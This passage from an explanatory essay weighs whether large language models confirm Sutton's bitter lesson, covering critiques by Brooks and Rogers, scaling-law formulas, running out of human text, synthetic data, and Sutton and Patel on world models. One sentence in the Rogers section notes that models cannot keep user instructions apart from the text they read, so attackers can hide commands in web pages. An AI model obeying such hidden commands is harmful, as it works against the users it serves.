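Brooks makes the same complaint about network design. Convolution, which Sutton's essay mentions approvingly, exists because people knew that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks estimates that making a network discover this would increase the computation needed for learning by many orders of magnitude. For most problems in 2019, someone also had to design a suitable network and a way of training it. The special chips that run trained networks efficiently also depend on engineers who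 work out which shortcuts leave the results unchanged.

Brooks concludes that researchers should count all the resources a solution uses, including human ingenuity, money and electricity. He notes that a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for computing, while a human brain runs on 20.

Brooks is right that labels carry knowledge, and a count of total human effort would have to include them. But Sutton's claim is about which methods win, and that depends on where the effort goes. Designing a color-correction stage requires someone who understands color vision, and the result doesn't help a system recognize voices. Anyone who recognizes a stop sign can label one, and the same learning program can use labels for anything. The first commenter on Brooks's post, who agreed with both Brooks and Sutton, similarly noted that learning large sets of filters from data worked better than using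 features researchers had designed by hand, such as SIFT.

His argument applies less to pretraining, because nobody labels the text. His point about network design has also weakened, because developers now use one design, the transformer, for nearly all language models and for many other tasks. Post-training fits his description much better than pretraining does. For example, a company that pays an attorney to write or grade legal answers is paying to have legal knowledge put into the model.

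### Rogers and the loophole

Anna Rogers, who studies language processing at the IT University of Copenhagen, distinguishes two readings of Sutton's essay. The soft reading is that approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to those that rely on computation. The hard reading is that scale is all you need.

Rogers doubts that many language researchers seriously believe the hard version. Large models still get facts wrong and pick up misleading patterns. They also fail to keep a user's instructions separate from the text they are processing, so an attacker can hide commands in a web page. No one knows how to fix these faults. Rogers treats the models' usefulness as a separate question and says that scale is enough for writing horoscopes.

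The dispute is therefore about whose knowledge the soft reading covers. Rogers grants that Sutton meant the knowledge of the researchers who build the system, but says this leaves "a giant loophole for handcrafted resources used for training". Rogers argues that if relying on human knowledge is a weakness in general, relying on it for training must be a critical weakness too.

Rogers thinks readers overlooked this because the essay starts with chess and Go. A game program can generate data for free by playing, its developers can choose which positions it learns from, and all the data is equally good. With text, somebody had to write the data, developers have to use whatever exists, and the quality depends on what the writer was trying to achieve. A program that predicts words treats a product review by a paid promoter much the same as one by a disappointed customer.

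Rogers concludes from this that scaling has "exacerbated rather than eliminated our dependence on handcrafted knowledge". It has also left researchers with less control over that knowledge, because nobody can read trillions of tokens the way a linguist could read all the grammar rules they had written.

Rogers uses Zipf's law to explain both why the approach works and where it fails. Under this law, the second most common word in a language occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. In a vocabulary of a million words that followed the law exactly, the 1,000 most common would make up about 52% of any long text, and the other 999,000 would share the rest. Almost any large sample of text therefore covers the common patterns without anyone having to define them. But the rare patterns form a long tail, which Rogers expects to stay "forever out of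 our reach". Developers don't know which patterns the model has missed, so they can only fix failures as they turn up.

That is too pessimistic for single words. Under the same assumptions, even the rarest of the million words would appear about a million times in 15 trillion words of text. Rogers's point applies better to combinations, such as an unusual medical history or a question about a small town's bylaws. There are vastly more combinations than words, and nobody has a list of them to check a training set against.

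Calling web text "handcrafted" also overlooks a difference between it and a grammar rule. Someone who writes a grammar rule has already found the general pattern, whereas someone who writes a forum post has only used the language, so the model has to find the grammar during training. But if the post also mentions when a treaty was signed, the model learns a fact that people had already established. Rogers's charge is therefore stronger for facts than for grammar.

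### FrontierMath

Rogers's most specific example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Rogers reports that OpenAI had exclusive access to the benchmark's data when it announced its results, and that the benchmark's creators had not disclosed this. Rogers argues that if a company with so much technical talent resorts to such tricks, it is a sign that the best strategy is to rely on human knowledge of the specific task.

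The facts in this account are OpenAI's access to the problems and the lack of disclosure. Rogers infers what they signal. Rogers doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, and allows that the company may only have used them to guide its choice of other training data. Rogers would still count that as deliberately injecting human-made patterns, but this milder use is also a supposition. A company could want access to a hard benchmark just to measure its progress.

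Rogers also mentions a later counterexample, Google's Gemini 3, which reportedly did better on FrontierMath without privileged access. Rogers would not accept that score at face value, because outsiders can't inspect a closed system and companies have strong incentives to report high numbers. If the score is sound, privileged access was not necessary to do well, and the episode is weak evidence about the best strategy. The example is better evidence about the incentives around benchmarks than about where mathematical ability comes from.

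### The case that human data is allowed

Defenders of language models can start with Sutton's wording. He wrote that researchers "seek to leverage their human knowledge of the domain", and he complained about "building in how we think we think". A developer who trains a model to predict text does neither. The developer doesn't need a theory of grammar, and the same program would train just as well on a language the developer cannot read.

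Sutton's own speech recognition example gives the defense more support. In slides for the ICLR conference, Rogers quotes Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of statistical speech recognition, who said that his recognizer improved every time he fired a linguist. Jelinek didn't need the linguists because he had recordings and transcripts that people had made. If training on human recordings didn't disqualify speech recognizers as examples of the bitter lesson, it is hard to see why training on human text should disqualify language models.

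A third argument is that the method isn't specific to language. In 2020, OpenAI trained a network with GPT-2's design to predict the pixels of images one after another. Researchers at Meta trained a similar network to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences, which evolution produced, although people had to read them in laboratories. The network picked up information about the proteins' three-dimensional shapes without anyone programming in how proteins fold. DeepMind's Gato handled Atari games and a robot arm as well as text. Since the learning method also works on data that contain hardly any human knowledge, the human knowledge in a language model comes from its training data.

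This argument shows that the method is general, but a particular model can still depend on people. Gato needed recordings of someone or something already playing games well, and a language model without human text would have nothing to predict.

Some of Sutton's reasons for expecting built-in knowledge to fail apply to human text better than others. Expert rules complicate a method, but training on text follows a very simple rule that can use almost any amount of computation as long as there is text to learn from. His points about divided effort and attachment to an approach do apply to human data. A company that spends a billion dollars on experts could have spent it on something else, and an industry now has reason to want expert data to remain necessary.

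Defenders have good reason to say that Sutton's 2019 essay permits human data. But this doesn't show that human data will continue to be enough, because Sutton based his warning on approaches that had also worked well for years.

### Sutton's verdicts

Sutton told Patel in September 2025 that language models are a way of putting in human knowledge, and he matched them to the stages in his essay. He said the models do better as developers put in more human knowledge, "so it feels good". In the essay, building in knowledge by hand also feels good before progress stalls. He called language models "in some ways" a classic case of the lesson, meaning that they resembled the methods that lose out.

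By August 2026 his answer was more balanced. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, he counted language models as both a positive and a negative example. They were positive because they made enormous scaling possible. Developers could let a model "drink in the internet", and a general method produced a much more capable system. But he also saw them as a negative example because that information eventually limits them, since the internet is finite and the world is far bigger than what people have stored on it. He said only that this "could be" a case of relying too much on human knowledge.

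The two verdicts share a prediction, but in 2026 Sutton gave language models clearer credit for what they had already achieved. He also counted knowledge from data as human knowledge, which the 2019 essay had not clearly done. A defender of language models could fairly object that he has changed the rule, because he had listed speech recognizers as a plain success even though they also depend on a limited stock of human recordings.

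The verdicts are easier to reconcile with the essay if the lesson is always a comparison between two methods. Speech recognizers that learned from recordings beat those that relied on phonetic rules, and language models have likewise beaten earlier programs built from grammar rules and dictionaries. In his negative verdict, Sutton compares language models with systems that would learn mainly from their own experience, none of which has overtaken them so far.

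Rogers agrees with Sutton that the models depend on people, but expects a different future. Rogers thinks this dependence is unavoidable when human knowledge is a large part of what a system has to model, as it is with language, because the world keeps changing and people have to keep describing it. Learning from experience would also harm people. For example, a company might train its customer service chatbot on real customers, who would suffer from its mistakes.

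Rogers therefore wants companies to acknowledge and reward the people whose writing they use, whereas Sutton wants to end the field's dependence on people. Rogers's proposal would require better data attribution, meaning methods that trace a model's output back to the training examples that influenced it.

### Three tests

Much of the disagreement over whether human knowledge is "built in" arises because the phrase can mean several different things. Three narrower questions separate them: whether the designer must understand the domain, who supplies the information the system learns from, and whether using more computation produces more of that information. The answers below are for a modern speech recognizer that learns from transcribed recordings, a current language model, and a Go program that learns only by playing against itself.

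| | Speech recognizer | Language model | Self-play Go program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the designer know the domain? | Very little; no phonetic rules | Very little for pretraining; more for post-training, where companies hire experts | Only the rules of the game |
| Who supplies the information? | People who speak and transcribe | Writers, annotators and paid experts, plus other models and automatic checks | The program's own games, scored by the rules |
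| Does the supply grow with compute? | Mostly no; new recordings need new speakers | Not for human writing; partly for synthetic data and for answers that a program can check | Yes; more compute means more games |

The speech recognizer and the language model are much alike. Anyone who accepts Sutton's speech example therefore has little reason to exclude pretraining from the bitter lesson, although paid expert work in post-training is closer to what he criticized. The Go program differs mainly on the last question. Its designers can turn more computing power directly into more experience, while language model developers also have to find more useful text or a substitute for it.

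## Do scaling laws show the power of computation or of human data?

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of text it was trained on and the compute used. Admirers of language models cite these formulas as evidence for Sutton's bitter lesson, since loss falls smoothly as compute increases. Critics reply that in the same formulas, loss also depends on how much text developers can find.

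### The law of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The loss followed a power law in each resource, provided the others were plentiful. For model size N, the formula was

L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

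where N_c is a fitted constant. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, however large the model already is. The exponent was 0.095 for the amount of text and 0.050 for compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues could change the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 and alter the loss by only a few percent. This result suits Sutton's argument well, because it means that a design choice researchers might have argued over for years mattered far less than scale.

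The amount of training text seemed to be a minor concern. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that, for compute C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text only as C^0.27. A developer with 100 times the compute should therefore train a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much text. But they warned that returns diminish if only one of the two grows.

Developers spent their money on larger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion, but all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

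### The Chinchilla correction

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind found that these models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one experiment, they set nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes within each, so the larger models got less text. The smallest models did badly because they had too few parameters, and the largest because they were trained on too little text. The best size was in between. By tracking how it changed as the budget grew, they concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion.

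Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, so measurements taken early in a run came before the learning rate had dropped. This made short training look less effective than it could be. Many of their models were also very small.

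To test the new rule, the DeepMind team trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, it averaged 67.5%, over 7 points more than Gopher.

### The formula and two examples

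Hoffmann and colleagues also summarized their runs in a pair of formulas:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

C ≈ 6ND

| Symbol | Meaning | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| L | Average loss per token, using natural logarithms | |
| N | Number of parameters | |
| D | Number of training tokens | |
| E | Loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because no one can predict text perfectly | 1.8172 |
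| A and a | Constants that set how much loss a limited model adds, and how fast it shrinks as N grows | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and b | The same for limited text | 2,085.43 and 0.3658 |
| C | Training compute, in arithmetic operations | |

The 6 in the second formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two go into making the prediction and about four into working out how to adjust the parameter.

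*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the corrected values. DeepMind had not released its raw data, so Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart. The original constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. These constants were off because the program searching for the best values had stopped too early, as one of Chinchilla's lead authors confirmed. The corrected constants give a ratio of about 20, in line with DeepMind's other two methods.

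The ratio stays nearly the same at every budget because a and b are nearly equal, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives. Model size and the amount of text therefore both grow roughly as the square root of compute. The table applies the corrected formula to Gopher, Chinchilla and three imaginary successors.

| Training run | N | D | Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | A/N^a | B/D^b | Loss |
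|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.9 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Ten times the size and ten times the text | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| 100 times the size, same text | 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 100 | 0.016 | 0.075 | 1.909 |
| Unlimited size, same text | Unlimited | 1.4 trillion | Unlimited | 0 | 0.075 | 1.892 |

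In the first example, a developer has 100 times Chinchilla's compute and increases model size (N) and training text (D) equally. Since compute is proportional to N times D, each grows tenfold, and the developer needs 14 trillion tokens. In the second example, no more text is available. The developer can use all the extra compute on a larger model, but the loss can't fall below E + B/D^b, which is 1.892. Even a model of unlimited size would therefore have a higher loss than the model in the first example.

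Compute can still replace some text. A model ten times Chinchilla's size would match its loss after reading about 390 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, using 2.8 times the compute. But each further increase in size saves less text, and by this formula no model could match Chinchilla with fewer than about 190 billion tokens.

### How far to trust the numbers

Later researchers have confirmed the constants and questioned the formula. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the same recovered runs and got almost identical values, but flexible statistical methods with no fixed formula fitted the data better. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, identified a specific fault. The Chinchilla formula adds the effects of size and text separately, so extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. In real training runs, increasing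 both together helps more than the formula predicts. The team, at Meta, proposed

L(N, D) = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E

where k is one more fitted constant, and k = 1 gives back the old formula. On Meta's own runs, the average error in predicting much larger models fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On a second set of runs it barely improved, from 2.5% to 2.3%. The two formulas can also recommend very different ratios of text to parameters at the largest budgets, with a gap that reaches a factor of 100.

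An October 2026 result casts more doubt on precise forecasts. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs and looked for all the constants that fitted at least as well as those the standard procedure returns. When they extended these fits to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of that difference arises because the standard procedure often misses the best fit. But even on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible one differed by a factor of 75. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) likewise cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models.

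The third decimal places in the table above are therefore only illustrative. The limit set by text is better supported, because all three formulas include such a limit. With unlimited model size, the Meta formula still gives a loss of E + (B/D^b)^k, and the 2020 law gives a loss that depends only on D.

### Is data the real limit?

*The Bitter Lesson Is Misunderstood* (kushalc, 2025) uses these formulas to argue that AI companies learned the wrong lesson from Sutton. Doubling the number of chips calls for about 1.41 times as many parameters and 1.41 times as much text. The essay says that developers have already used more or less the whole internet, and that "there is no second Internet". On this account, the amount of available data determines how much computation is worth buying.

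The square-root rule is sound, but it only shows how to reach a given loss with the least compute when text is free and unlimited. A developer who runs short of text can still use more compute, at the worse rate of exchange described above. The formula also counts each token once, regardless of who wrote it. In a discussion of the essay, kushalc agreed that automatic checks on a model's answers could supply "essentially unlimited amounts of data", and denied that scaling was dead.

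Scaling laws also hold without human examples. In 2021 the researcher Andy Jones found them for programs that learned the board game Hex by playing against themselves. Self-play turns compute into data, so there is no need to ask which of the two is responsible for the improvement. Language models looked much the same as long as the web held far more text than anyone could train on, because compute was then the scarce resource.

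### What each improvement costs

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord accepts that scaling has produced very impressive systems but argues that the returns on each unit of compute are extremely poor. With the 2020 exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

That figure makes scaling look less effective than it is, because it includes loss that no model could remove. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, halving the avoidable loss, the part above E, takes about 49 times the compute and seven times the text. Ord estimates that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. If developers divided that compute well between model size and training text, each step was enough to remove slightly more than half of the avoidable loss. Users noticed large improvements, so a small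 change in loss can matter a great deal in practice.

If the price of computation halved every two years, a 49-fold increase in compute on a constant budget would take about 11 years. AI companies have increased compute much faster by spending more, which they can't do forever. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that, at the current pace, a leading training system would cost $140 billion in 2028. Once spending stops rising, compute would grow by a factor of 1.4 a year instead of 3.55.

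In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker asked whether bigger is always better. Hooker later argued in "On the Slow Death of Scaling" that size is losing its value. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Hooker's evidence includes small models that beat much larger, older ones. Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 outperforms BLOOM, though it has only 4.5% as many parameters.

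More text alone can't explain the first of these results. Under the corrected formula, an 8-billion-parameter model can't get below a loss of 1.99 even with unlimited text, whereas a 180-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter should reach 1.93. The comparison is rough because the constants vary with the text and vocabulary, but the smaller model's advantage probably came from things the formula leaves out, such as better-chosen text, better training methods and post-training. Hooker's examples are evidence against measuring progress by parameter count. They are weaker evidence about compute, since a developer can use just as much compute on a small model by training it for longer.

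A scaling law also predicts only the loss on a particular kind of text. Web pages contain a lot of gossip and advertising and very little advanced mathematics, so a model can get better at predicting the web without getting much better at proofs. Developers can improve the abilities they want by changing the mix of text, without changing N, D or C.

### How much human text is left

In the standard estimate, *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI put the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Silicon Canals gives the 90% range as 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

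Epoch AI says it raised its earlier estimate because carefully filtered web pages proved as useful as more selective sources and because models can learn from the same text several times. The second reason alone raised the estimate by a factor of two to five. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix ...* still cited the 300 trillion figure in August 2026.

We can roughly estimate when the supply might run out from the compute used to train current models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the highest estimate for any model in the Epoch AI database that Our World in Data charts. If all of that had gone into pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 2.8 trillion parameters and would have been trained on 56 trillion tokens. Using 300 trillion tokens at the same ratio would take 29 times as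 much compute. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and at that rate a run of this size would happen around the start of 2029.

The uncertainty about the stock shifts the date by only a few years, because compute grows so quickly. A stock of 100 trillion tokens moves the date up to mid-2027, and one of 1,000 trillion delays it to the fall of 2030. Developers now spend part of their compute on RL, which would delay these dates because it uses no new web text. But they also often train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run, and this would bring the dates forward. The largest K2 model had about 40 tokens per parameter.

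The supply also varies by language. Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. If Chinese had the same share of the 300 trillion tokens, it would account for about 4 trillion, roughly a quarter of the number used to pretrain the largest K2 model.

People keep writing, but new web pages are a less reliable source of human text than old ones. In a Pew Research Center analysis of nearly half a million English-language pages, more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's launch showed significant signs of AI authorship, though detection software makes mistakes (Linford, 2026, *A third of the new web is now machine-written*). The Next Web reports that AI companies have been buying second-hand books and cutting them up to get text from before 2022.

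*Is AI progress slowing down?* quotes Ilya Sutskever telling Reuters in November 2024 that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever". In a talk the next month, he compared data to fossil fuel. People built up the internet over decades, and developers are now using it much faster than anyone can replace it. The comparison works for the rate of use, but training doesn't destroy text the way an engine burns oil. Developers can train on the same text again or use it to make more.

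### Getting more from the same text

Epoch AI's allowance for repeated text relies on experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, who in 2023 trained about 400 models on limited amounts of data. Up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as the same quantity of new text. Further passes helped less and less, and eventually not at all. In balanced training, compute grows as the square of the amount of text, so a fivefold gain in usable text supports 25 times as much compute. At recent rates, compute grows that much in a little over two years. The 300 trillion tokens already include the gain from repetition.

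*Pre-training under infinite compute*, a 2025 study by Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues at Stanford University, examines how best to train a language model when text is limited but compute is not. The researchers used just 200 million tokens. When they trained larger models for more passes over this text, the models began to memorize it and got worse at predicting other text. Penalizing large parameter values about 30 times more strongly than usual prevented this. The researchers then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimated that the ordinary method would need about five times as much text to match the loss of this combined method.

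B and b therefore describe how well one way of training extracts information from text, so the limit E + B/D^b applies to that method, and a better one can lower it. The Stanford method lowers it by using more computation, as Sutton's lesson would predict. But it was tested on 200 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of what developers now use. The researchers' own scaling laws predict that the advantage continues with more data, but Mlodozeniec and Frei found such predictions to be fragile.

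### Synthetic data

Most large developers now use text written by models. The Next Web reports that Microsoft trained Phi-4 on 50 types of synthetic data totaling about 400 billion tokens, and that Nvidia has released a synthetic dataset of about 10 trillion tokens.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital in August 2026 that this is "just a big mistake". He and Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder of Oak Lab, gave two reasons. Javed's is that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. Sonya Huang, the host, suggested that developers could simply choose the dataset that lowers the loss more. Javed replied by asking who would generate the data if all the engineers at the AI companies went on vacation. He gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Experts would have to work out what the right training data looked like before anyone could produce it.

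Sutton's reason is that synthetic data is wrong. A small program generates it, so it describes a small world, but the real world is immensely complex (he and Javed call this the big world hypothesis). For example, no program can generate accurate data about what another person is thinking or how a robot's motors will wear. Huang objected that some newer self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation with good results. Javed answered that large teams of engineers built those simulators and corrected them whenever they failed to match real roads. He doesn't object to simulators that an agent learns from its own experience and can correct for itself.

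Javed is right that people direct the work. But a person can write one set of instructions and have a model apply it to a billion web pages, so the human effort doesn't have to grow with the amount of data, as it does when experts are paid for each example. Rogers also objects that synthetic text rests on the same human knowledge as the model that wrote it. This is true of the facts in the text, but a model can also combine facts, practice a method on new problems or explain something more clearly than the original page did.

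Experiments support a limited case for synthetic data. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Feiyang Kang and colleagues at Meta trained over 1,000 models on different data mixtures. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained only on ordinary pages. Training on rephrased pages alone gave no speedup, and training on textbook-style synthetic text alone led to notably higher loss on many kinds of text.

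Experiments on model collapse fit this pattern. A 2024 *Nature* study by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, described in The Next Web, found that models get worse when each generation trains on the previous one's output. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that this happens when developers replace human text with synthetic text, but not when they keep the human text and add synthetic text to it.

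Microsoft used GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI, to produce much of the synthetic data for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. Phi-4 outscored GPT-4o on a set of competition mathematics problems, 80.4% to 74.6%, so it was not limited to its teacher's level. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Phi-4 scored 3.0% and GPT-4o scored 39.4%. Part of that gap comes from Phi-4's size, since a smaller model can store fewer facts. But synthetic exercises can also teach a method much more readily than they can supply facts the generating model doesn't know.

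Sutton's examples (another person's thoughts and the wear in a motor) are facts of that kind. His objection is strong for a system that must deal with particular people and machines, but weaker for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check synthetic answers and discard the wrong ones. The finished dataset then contains information the original model lacked.

### People learn from far less text

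A person learns language from a tiny fraction of what a model reads. *Headroom for AI development* starts from a reading speed of 300 words a minute, or about 6.5 tokens a second. Speech is about half as fast, and people spend much of the day asleep or doing things that involve no language, so the essay assumes an average of one token a second. At that rate, a person would need 31 years to take in a billion tokens. That rate is probably too high, since it amounts to about 66,000 words a day.

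| Learner | Tokens of text or speech | Compared with a person aged 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Person aged 31 | 1 billion | 1 |
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 1,400 |
| Olmo 3 (pretraining) | Up to 5.9 trillion | Up to 5,900 |
| Largest K2 model (pretraining) | 15.1 trillion | 15,100 |

Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model of unlimited size trained on only a billion tokens would have a loss of at least 2.88, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla. It would give the true next token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 6%, while Chinchilla would give it 14%. The smallest training runs used to fit the formula had about 5 billion tokens, so this estimate extrapolates a little beyond the data.

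*Headroom for AI development* considers several explanations for the gap. One is that people get better text, but Microsoft's Phi models, trained on unusually carefully chosen data, have needed about 10 trillion tokens. Another is that evolution did much of the learning in advance. The essay counters that the brain-related parts of the human genome hold only about 2 billion bits, roughly a hundredth of what a large language model stores. That doesn't rule out the evolutionary explanation, because a genome doesn't need to store a language if it can specify a good way of learning one. The program that trains a language model is also very short.

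People also see, hear and touch things. To account for this, the essay multiplies the billion tokens by a thousand, based loosely on the saying that a picture is worth a thousand words. Models would still need about ten times as much data. But a multiplier taken from a proverb is unreliable, and if the true figure were ten times higher, this part of the gap would disappear.

The comparison is also unfair to the models in one respect, because no 31-year-old can write in dozens of languages, answer legal questions and program in most computer languages. A person who set out to learn all of that would have to read far more than a billion tokens. The gap is clearest for skills that children and models both learn, such as grammar and ordinary conversation. Children prove that these skills can be learned from thousands of times less text than current pretraining uses.

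## Does predicting human text teach a model about the world?

Children learn from less data than language models do, and from a different kind. A child can push a cup off a table and watch it fall, whereas pretraining only shows a model what people have written. Sutton thinks this difference is fundamental. He told Patel in September 2025 that a system trained to imitate people's words isn't really building a world model, by which he means something that can predict what will happen, including the effects of the system's own actions. In his view, the people who wrote the text have a world model, and the language model only copies how they talk.

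### Sutton's argument

Sutton argues that a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to stop a tap from dripping. Pretraining has taught the model which words a person might write in reply, but it never involved turning a wrench and seeing whether the dripping stopped.

Sutton also objected that the model's predictions have no effect on anything: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." He concluded that the model has no goal, and so isn't intelligent by the definition he prefers, from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who called intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel suggested that the model's goal was to predict the next token, Sutton replied that this doesn't count because it doesn't change the world.

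Sutton argues that without a goal, nothing makes one answer right and another wrong. In RL, the right action is the one that brings more reward, so a system can test a belief by acting on it. He thinks language models have no such test, so he also rejects them as a starting point for later learning.

People often write down what happened, so the claim that text teaches only what people say is the weakest part of this argument. To predict the word after "We left the ice in the sun and it", a model has to predict what ice does. Branwen's case for scaling relied on examples like this. Sutton's point about actions is stronger, because text records the results of other people's actions and not the model's own.

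Pretraining does have a right answer in a narrow sense, which is the token that came next, whether or not the text is true. Patel asked whether next-token prediction isn't exactly what Sutton wants, a prediction that the system corrects when it is wrong. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world does in response. Patel is describing pretraining, when the model observes the next token and learns to predict it, while Sutton is describing what happens once people use the model and the next token becomes its action. The model then acts on habits it learned by predicting writers.

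### What counts as a world model?

Patel's best counterexample in the interview was the language model that earned a gold medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which seemed to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is different because a proof follows from its assumptions by computation, whereas a system has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. This concession limits the argument about goals to pretraining, because developers now also put most leading models through RL.

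In a follow-up essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel concedes that nobody specifically trains language models to predict how their actions will affect the world. But he uses them to learn about biology and history, and he thinks they have clearly formed a deep representation of the world. He argues that anyone who refuses to call this a world model is defining the term by the process that supposedly produces one, rather than by what it lets a system do.

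Patel is right that the test should be what a model can do. If critics say a model can't do something without the right kind of training, and it then does it, they should change their minds. But a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. A model that has read thousands of descriptions of falling cups can say what a falling cup will do without having learned anything that applies to an unfamiliar object. A good test therefore has to include situations the training text doesn't cover.

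### Is imitation a kind of reinforcement learning?

Patel also argues that Sutton draws too sharp a line between imitation and experience. "Imitation learning is just short horizon RL," he writes. In RL, an episode is one attempt from its beginning to its final reward. On Patel's account, each episode in pretraining is one token long, and the language model guesses that token and gets a reward for guessing well.

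This claim can be checked with a little calculus. Let p(x\*) be the probability that the model gives to the true next token, x\*. Pretraining changes the parameters in the direction that raises log p(x\*) fastest, which is its gradient:

pretraining update = ∇ log p(x\*)

For the RL version, the model samples a token and gets a reward of 1 if it is x\* and 0 if it isn't. Its average reward is therefore p(x\*). The policy gradient, the direction that raises the average reward fastest, is

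RL update = ∇ p(x\*) = p(x\*) × ∇ log p(x\*)

The last step holds because the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p. For any one token, the two updates point in the same direction, but the RL update is smaller because it is multiplied by p(x\*).

The sentence "birds eat seeds" from the first section shows how much this matters. A language model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The table shows how strongly each method pushes up the score of the true token. If the model gives that token probability p, the push is 1 − p for pretraining and, on average, p(1 − p) for RL.

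| True token | Probability p | Push in pretraining | Average push in RL | Average guesses until the first reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| birds | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 |
| eat | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 10 |
| seeds | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 |

Pretraining teaches the model most when it gave the true token a low probability. RL teaches it very little in that case, because the model has to produce the token by chance before it can be rewarded. If that probability is one in a million, this takes a million guesses on average, whereas pretraining shows the model the token immediately. A trainer could cancel the difference by setting the reward for a correct guess at 1/p(x\*) instead of 1, so Patel's claim is true for a suitable choice of reward.

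With the simple reward of 1, the two methods also lead to different behavior. Suppose people continue a certain sentence with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. Pretraining leads the model to give those same probabilities, which describe what people say. RL trains the model to decide what to say, and the model does best by always choosing "yes". That choice is right 60% of the time, compared with 52% if the model guesses in the same proportions as people.

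The calculation also leaves out the part of RL that matters most to Sutton, which is learning from the consequences of actions. In pretraining, the model's choice never affects what comes next, because teacher forcing always returns it to the true text. In chess, a bad move changes the position, and the player has to continue from there. Much of the difficulty of RL is working out which of many earlier actions led to a reward, and that problem doesn't arise in one-token episodes. Patel has shown that imitation and RL can be parts of one mathematical family, but a model can't learn the consequences of its actions from episodes where those actions don't affect what follows.

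### Othello boards and planetary orbits

To test whether prediction produces a world model, researchers have trained small networks on data from worlds with known rules. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They then trained small programs, called probes, to read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. The probes succeeded, and when the researchers altered the stored position, the network's predicted moves changed to match. Many people took this as evidence that predicting a sequence can produce a model of whatever generates it.

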